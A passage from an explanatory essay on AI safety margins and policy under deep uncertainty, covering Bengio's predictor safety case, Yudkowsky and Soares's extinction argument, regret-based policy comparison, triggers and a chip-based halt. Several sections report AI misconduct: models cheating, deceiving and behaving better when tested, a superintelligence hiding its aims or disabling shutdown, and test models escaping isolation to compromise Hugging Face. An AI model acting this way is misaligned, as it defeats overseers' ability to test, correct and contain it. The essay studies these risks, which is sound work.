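3. Separate software, which people can inspect, decides whether to release each answer. It asks the predictor how much the answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

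Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The main theorem limits the chance of this:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Suppose a huge number of untrained predictors were chosen at random and grouped by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

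Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would take many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, only 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ predictors would make all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

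The errors probably wouldn't be independent, though. If one predictor in a million failed to recognize a certain style of manipulation, it might approve all 10,000 replies, and R would be at least one in a million. Similarly, a single flood can disable all of a reactor's backup generators.

They expect C to be small because nothing in the training favours dangerous predictors. Researchers cannot calculate either number in practice. They could examine many trained predictors, and finding several dangerous ones would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. But if they examined 3,000 and found none, they could conclude only that the share of dangerous predictors was probably below 1 in 1,000.

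Small risks can also add up across many answers. Suppose the software releases any answer that raises the odds of a disaster by 10% or less. If those odds start at one in a million, 100 such answers could raise them to more than 1%. So Bengio and colleagues also set a limit for the whole series of answers, but one still has to check or assume that a real system stays within it.

The design is meant to become safer as it becomes more capable, because more computing brings the predictor closer to the honest estimate. It can decline to answer when it is uncertain, which limits the harm if it is weak. But the data limit how accurate the honest estimate can be. An honest predictor trained on the physics of early 1954 could still have treated lithium-7 as inert and underestimated Castle Bravo's yield.

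If the argument is right, it largely removes uncertainty about whether the predictor has hidden goals. It remains uncertain whether the data reveal the important dangers and whether people have specified the right harms. The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. The system is supposed to explain its reasoning in words, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it might have beliefs it can't put into words.

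Another problem is that companies want AI that acts. In an interview with Wiblin, Bengio says that a predictor could first improve the safeguards around existing AI agents. LawZero is also working on agents built on top of the predictor, but the present safety argument doesn't cover them. These agents would reintroduce goals, though in separate software that people could inspect.

The safety case is mostly theoretical so far. The 2026 paper lists what the labelling software must do but contains no finished method, and leaves most empirical testing to future work. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to it. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing facilities in Canada.

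### The argument that no margin is possible

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, believe that no margin would be enough for *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that building it with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, break the argument into four claims:

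1. Current methods can produce superintelligence.
2. Its goals would not protect human survival, because developers can neither specify nor inspect the goals that training produces.
3. It would overpower human oversight and escape containment.
4. The first lethal failure would be final, and would come without a usable warning.

If the fourth claim is true, engineers can't find the right margin in the usual way, by learning from failures. They learned a good deal from the failed early launches of new rockets, but nobody would be left to learn from a superintelligence that had killed everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers usually can't repair once it has left.

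A superintelligence might also work against its safeguards. Unlike a tsunami hitting a sea wall, it could look for the weakest barrier, so past failure rates would be a poor guide to how well the barriers would hold. It could attack several barriers at once or disable the mechanism for shutting it down. Adding more barriers of the same kind would then give little extra protection.

Tests on weaker AI systems may not predict how stronger ones will behave, just as TeGenero's tests on monkeys did not predict how its drug would affect people. A weak AI may behave well only because it is too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. A misaligned AI that understood its situation could also hide its aims until it was confident that people could not stop it.

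If designers follow Sandberg's rule and assume an opponent with no upper limit on its abilities, no barrier is strong enough. The remaining options are to ensure that the AI is not an opponent or to not build it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty against building it.

### Learning from weaker systems

Critics reply that developers will build many systems between today's harmless ones and an unbeatable one, and will learn from failures that people survive. *Beyond Alignment* argues for this approach, noting that carmakers add seatbelts and airbags because they can't prevent every crash, and that regulators can withdraw a drug when side effects appear. This is good advice for most AI, but it works only while failures are survivable, and Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about the first failure that people would not survive.

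Gradual progress makes a warning more likely, because it puts more generations of misaligned AI between the first that might try to take control and the first that would succeed. Suppose each generation has a 20% chance of acting too early and revealing itself. The chance of at least one warning is 67% if there are five generations in between, and 20% if there is only one. Developers still have to respond to the warning and fix the cause, not just the behaviour they noticed.

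Current models provide some support for both sides. Researchers have caught them cheating and deceiving people, so weaker systems do reveal some faults before those faults become catastrophic. But some models behave better when they recognise a test, so good test results are weaker evidence than bad ones.

Other critics dispute the premises. Barrett and colleagues note that the experiments in which AI learned the wrong goals used narrow systems, and that researchers disagree about whether the results apply to language models. They also cite a RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on how hard it is to support a claim that extinction is inevitable.

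The conclusion depends on all four claims being true, so certainty is hard to justify. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be 41%. At 30% each, it would be 0.8%. Even the lower figure is about 160 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of the annual chance of a core melt, and the outcome would be vastly worse. A reader can therefore reject the certainty in the book's title and still find the danger unacceptable.

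The argument also applies only to current methods of training AI and, as Barrett and colleagues point out, leaves aside others such as Bengio's. If developers could build a very capable predictor without goals, the second claim might be false for that system, and its safety would no longer depend on winning a contest with it.

### Changing what needs to be known

Barrett and colleagues sort decisions by how far people can observe and test the system. The examples in the second column are only illustrations.

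| What people can test | Example | Main evidence | How they can check the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole system | a safety valve | direct measurement | against the system itself |
| Part of its behaviour | an AI model already in use | tests and experience with similar systems | partly, with some doubt remaining |
| Only its predecessors | a new reactor of a familiar type | earlier designs, tested parts and established theory | against precedent and theory |
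| Nothing similar | superintelligence | analogies and contested theories | only by judging the reasoning |

They argue that designers can sometimes move a decision into a better-understood class by changing the system or the decision itself. The proposed fuel limit for microreactors has a similar effect.

A small team spent 12 weeks testing their method on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, that makes robots for use alongside people. The company wanted to write its software with an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming, but the argument covered only Google's internal use and relied on Google's oversight. Reviewers took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion in damage, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

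The team stopped relying mainly on the model's limits and redefined the system to include the checks on new code, the robots' ability to cope with faulty software, and the means of withdrawing it. Approval would last three months, and any new version of the model would need fresh checks. The team also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for better safeguards and more evidence. These changes let the company rely more on engineering practices it already understood.

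This is useful for the many decisions in which AI is one part of a larger system, but the exercise was not based on a real company or test data. The team listed 18 objections to its own safety case and left most of them unresolved. One objection was that the safeguards might share a weakness and fail together.

The approach is much harder to apply to superintelligence, because redesigning the surroundings helps only if the AI can't overpower them. Designers would have to change the AI itself, then find out whether small versions were a good guide to large ones. One worry for RobotCorp's decision-maker was that the company might keep postponing the choice this way without ever finding an adequate test. At some point it would have to decide whether to go ahead while still uncertain about safety.

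## Choosing AI policy when forecasts disagree

A company unsure whether to use an AI agent can wait for better evidence. Governments have less room to wait because developers keep building more capable models. Governments also lack an agreed forecast. Some experts expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and others expect it to kill everyone. Researchers at RAND developed a method for comparing policies without first settling which forecast is right.

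### Testing policies against many futures

Planners usually predict the future and then pick the policy that suits it best. This works poorly under what Lempert, a RAND researcher, calls *deep uncertainty*, where people don't know or don't agree how likely the possible futures are, or how actions lead to results. Rival predictions can then cause deadlock, and a single confident one can leave everyone unprepared for a surprise. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe an alternative called *robust decision making*. Analysts using it go through roughly these steps:

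1. List the possible policies, the goals, and the unknowns that could affect the result.
2. Use a computer model to run each policy through hundreds or thousands of plausible futures.
3. Find the conditions in which each policy fails.
4. Repair the policies, often by adding a rule for changing course if a warning sign appears, and test them again.
5. Prefer a policy that does acceptably well in most futures and fails least badly in the rest.

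In an early study of climate policy, RAND researchers compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither. They used a model with 30 uncertain inputs to generate 1,611 futures. All of these matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten. The tax alone did best if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily, but only by a small margin over the combination. Otherwise the combination did best. The researchers then searched by computer for other futures that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

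### Regret

One way to measure how badly a policy can fail is by its *regret*, the gap between its result in a given future and the best result any available policy would have had in that future.

In this invented example, a government scores three AI policies on a single scale of benefits minus harms. It can carry on without new restrictions, prepare by paying for defences and monitoring, or halt the development of more capable AI. It gives slow progress a 70% chance, fast progress with clear warnings 20%, and a sudden disaster 10%. The regrets are in brackets.

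| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress with warnings | Sudden disaster | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 (0) | 60 (10) | −100 (110) | 72 | 110 |
| Prepare | 80 (20) | 70 (0) | −20 (30) | 68 | 30 |
| Halt | 20 (80) | 10 (60) | 10 (0) | 17 | 80 |

Carrying on has the highest expected value, because it does best in the most likely future. Preparing has the smallest maximum regret, because it is never more than 30 points behind the best choice. A government that compared only the worst result of each policy would halt. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, calls decisions made by this rule "often too conservative". Here, halting would score 60 points lower than preparing in each of the two milder futures and 30 points higher in the worst one.

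The government can also calculate how much the chance of disaster could change before preparing stopped being the best choice. If the other two futures keep their relative odds, preparing has the highest expected value when the chance of disaster is between about 14% and 67%. Someone who puts the chance at 20% and someone who puts it at 60% can therefore support the same policy without settling their disagreement.

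Minimising the largest regret does not always favour the middle option. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies by their largest regret across competing models and finds that this ranking favours faster cuts in emissions.

### Which futures count

Calculating regret doesn't require probabilities, but someone still has to decide which futures to include. This table shows how that decision changes the largest regrets in the example.

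| Futures included | Carry on | Prepare | Halt | Smallest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 110 | 30 | 80 | Prepare |
| No sudden disaster | 10 | 20 | 80 | Carry on |
| A disaster so severe that preparing barely helps (−1,000 if the government carries on, −900 if it prepares) | 1,010 | 910 | 80 | Halt |
| The severe disaster, plus a future in which a halt drives development into a reckless secret programme (40, 50 and −1,000) | 1,010 | 910 | 1,050 | Prepare |

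Each policy comes out best at least once, so a dispute about probabilities can become a dispute about which futures are plausible. Expected value has the same weakness, since leaving a future off the list amounts to giving it a probability of zero. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to build a range of scenarios, including ones nobody has prepared for, and warns against planning around futures that merely seem comfortable and probable.

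The recommendation also depends on which policies are compared. Suppose someone adds an all-out civil defence programme to the original example, and it scores −10, −10 and 80. Its largest regret is 110, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best possible result in the disaster from 10 to 80, which increases the largest regret for preparing to 100. The largest regret for halting is still 80, so halting becomes the recommended policy.

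RAND's analysts often reduce the influence of any one extreme case by counting the futures in which a policy does acceptably well. This is sensible for a city planning its water supply, but harder to defend when one of the futures is human extinction, because extinction would count as just one bad result among thousands.

No published study appears to have applied the full method to AI policies. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues for using it but doesn't run an analysis. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal to build the necessary software, says its author had not seen any such modelling for AI governance. It also warns that if several think tanks adopted versions of one model, they might all miss the same danger, which would be a common-cause failure among advisers.

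The main obstacle is probably building the model. Climate researchers could discard any simulated future that didn't match fifty years of economic data. AI researchers have a much shorter record and no agreed account of how, say, a licensing law changes the chance of a catastrophe. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by the forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, suggests a simpler test, which is to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. It claims that many proposals fail this test. A story can expose a missing step in a plan, but it covers only one future.

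### Collingridge's dilemma

If governments wait until they know more about AI's effects, they may lose the power to change them. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

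Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised decision-makers to assume they would make mistakes and to favour choices whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of turning out harmful. One version earns 10 points a year for ten years if safe and loses 20 points a year if harmful, and nobody can withdraw it. Another earns only 8 points a year if safe, but people can withdraw it after one bad year.

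- The permanent version is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 points.
- The reversible version is worth 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 20 = 60 points.

The reversible version is better when the chance of harm is above 10%. Below that, the earnings lost by choosing it are worth more than the ability to correct a mistake.

People learn about a technology by using it as well as by waiting, so waiting is not always the cautious choice. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both ways of learning. Using the technology is risky if nobody can undo it, and waiting delays the benefits. The paper treats a limit on the speed of development as a principled way to restrain companies that impose risks on everyone else. But it says the 2023 call for a pause now seems premature, because more powerful models have done no significant harm and researchers have learned a great deal from them.

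### Building resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should focus on making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic laws, and that superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse.

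Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but also want to seriously reform them. They favour many kinds of defence, including aligning the models, and say that resilience is the most neglected and "must become central".

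*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post about a paper by Bernardi and colleagues, describes three forms of resilience: avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them, and remedying the damage. If hackers use AI to shut down a power grid, for example, the remedy is a grid that engineers can restart from nothing. This works whatever caused the failure. The safety margin is the spare time before backup power runs out, so a hospital with three days of generator fuel has a margin of one day if the grid takes two days to restart. An attack that also stops fuel deliveries might not affect the hospital during those two days, but one that doubles the repair time would leave it without power for a day.

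No government can afford every such measure. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests prioritizing measures that would help in many futures and inexpensive measures that protect against the most severe futures.

Resilience works well if AI progresses slowly, or if harm comes from many separate attacks that society can survive and learn from. It also wastes little if the fears prove wrong, since a power grid that restarts quickly is also useful after a storm. It would fail against an AI that could overpower every defence at once, so people who believe that superintelligence allows no safety margin find it inadequate.

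Even in milder futures, governments may have too little time to prepare. A follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, estimates that keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation can gain a few months at most, because rivals soon match the leading models. It concludes that governments should use those months to prepare. But it also accepts that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. If institutions change slowly, preparing may take far longer than a few months, and attackers could act before defenders are ready.

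The essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its new abilities and risks can surprise even its developers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to watch for one such surprise by testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first trial, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. This is evidence that AI cannot yet replace researchers. But AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone, and METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that it already does.

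### Commitments that take effect later

Other researchers want governments and companies to agree now on what they will do if particular evidence appears. A sceptic who thinks the evidence will never appear gives up little by agreeing, so people with very different forecasts can sign the same commitment. Such a commitment would also address the complaint in the follow-up essay that people who call for extraordinary measures rarely say where they would stop.

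Mengesha proposes a public registry for such commitments. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of vital infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies could also put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act.

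The registry is meant to help with a problem economists have seen in experiments. In games modelled on climate change, players stop contributing to a common defence when nobody knows where the catastrophic threshold lies. They would all prefer to cooperate, but each doubts that the others will act. Published plans would show what other people intend to do about the threshold, though not where it is.

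Triggers suit a future in which danger grows gradually and leaves measurable signs. They work badly if a model hides its abilities, or if the response takes longer than the warning allows. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a government that needs six months to act must set its trigger at a third of the dangerous level. If compute grows ninefold every six months, the trigger must be a ninth of that level.

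An early trigger also produces more false alarms. Suppose a test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If one model in 10 is dangerous, half of the alarms are false, and if one in 100 is dangerous, 11 out of 12 alarms are false. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed dangers let harm build up unseen. A company can rewrite its own triggers, as Anthropic did, so a trigger set in law should be harder to abandon under pressure.

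Few countries could run such a system today. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, recommends setting capability thresholds in advance wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and keeping people able to take over from an AI system or shut it down. But fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, which provide some of the evidence that triggers depend on.

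### A halt or a ban

Supporters of a halt think a trigger may come too late. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that nobody knows how to identify the points of no return in AI development, and that people might recognise one only after passing it. Barnett works at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, but he makes a more limited case in this paper than they do in their book. He argues that governments should act now to keep the ability to stop AI development later.

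The plan depends on AI chips. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Governments could require large groups of chips to be kept in monitored data centres and forbid any training run that used more than a set amount of computing. They would also restrict research that made smaller runs more dangerous, and check one another's compliance. People could continue to use existing models unless they were catastrophically dangerous.

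Once someone has trained a dangerous model, control becomes much harder. A model that took 100,000 chips to train might run on a handful, and its weights would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Even a government that deleted every copy could not prove to its rivals that it had done so. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make a halt harder, and considers only four readily reversible and five almost impossible to reverse, including progress in training methods and the release of a dangerous model.

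How long the option will last is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors cannot find groups of fewer than 100. If training takes as long as it does now, developers could train the model without being detected after about 6.3 years at the slower rate and 1.7 years at the faster one.

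In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has set safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and forced dissolution for companies. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls so that nobody builds superintelligence elsewhere. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

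In support of the bill, Sanders's office cites models that have already escaped controls. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI disclosed in July that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. These incidents are good evidence that companies' controls are unreliable. They also give some support to people who prefer triggers, because they provided warning without killing anyone.

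A halt does best if disaster would be sudden and irreversible. If AI would have been safe, a halt is the worst choice, because people go without cures and other benefits during it. Its supporters assume that warnings may never come, and that a halt is easier to reverse than a dangerous model. The second assumption is fairly plausible, since governments can lift a ban. But they cannot make up for the lost time, and a new department with powers over research might be hard to close.

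Critics doubt that anyone could enforce a halt. The follow-up essay by the resilience camp points out that countries have needed decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military action to limit nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium that is hard to obtain. It argues that AI has no comparable bottleneck because the main techniques are widely known. Barnett answers that advanced chips are one for now, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The critics' argument becomes stronger as chips spread and training methods improve, which is also why Barnett wants to act soon.

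The bill's definition is another difficulty. The sponsors' summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Under the summary's wording, a court might find that models already in use are illegal. The press release's wording is less likely to cover current models, but it lets developers get closer to the danger before the ban applies.

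### When a robust policy backfires

A policy can look good in every future considered and still do harm in a way that nobody considered. In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025), DiGiovanni distinguishes whether a policy's aim is worth achieving from whether the policy would achieve it without causing greater harm elsewhere. Work on AI safety could fail the second test if, for example, it made companies complacent or raised the risk of war between great powers.

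All three approaches could backfire in this way. With better defences, a government might conclude that it can safely allow more dangerous models. If a trigger is published, developers know how far they can go without setting it off. Barnett warns that countries expecting a ban might stockpile chips, which would make the ban harder to enforce.

This objection is a good reason to test a policy on a small scale and look for side effects, but not a reason to do nothing, since carrying on as before can also have unforeseen effects. If unknown harms are equally likely either way, they cancel out, and the choice should depend on the known differences between the policies. The objection is stronger against policies that would be hard to undo once harm appeared.

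People in all three camps could support some of the same cheap, reversible measures. Barnett wants governments to track chips and require developers to report their models' abilities and any incidents. None of this would stop research. A system of triggers would need much of the same information, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy.

They are much less likely to agree on whether a developer should publish the weights of a highly capable model. Kapoor and colleagues expect such models to remain widely available, and would prepare society for them. Barnett would try to prevent the release of a dangerous one, because nobody could recall it. Collingridge's reasoning supports delay here, since a developer can publish the weights later but can't withdraw them once they are published. But delay would also keep defenders from using the model to find and repair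 weaknesses before attackers had anything as good.
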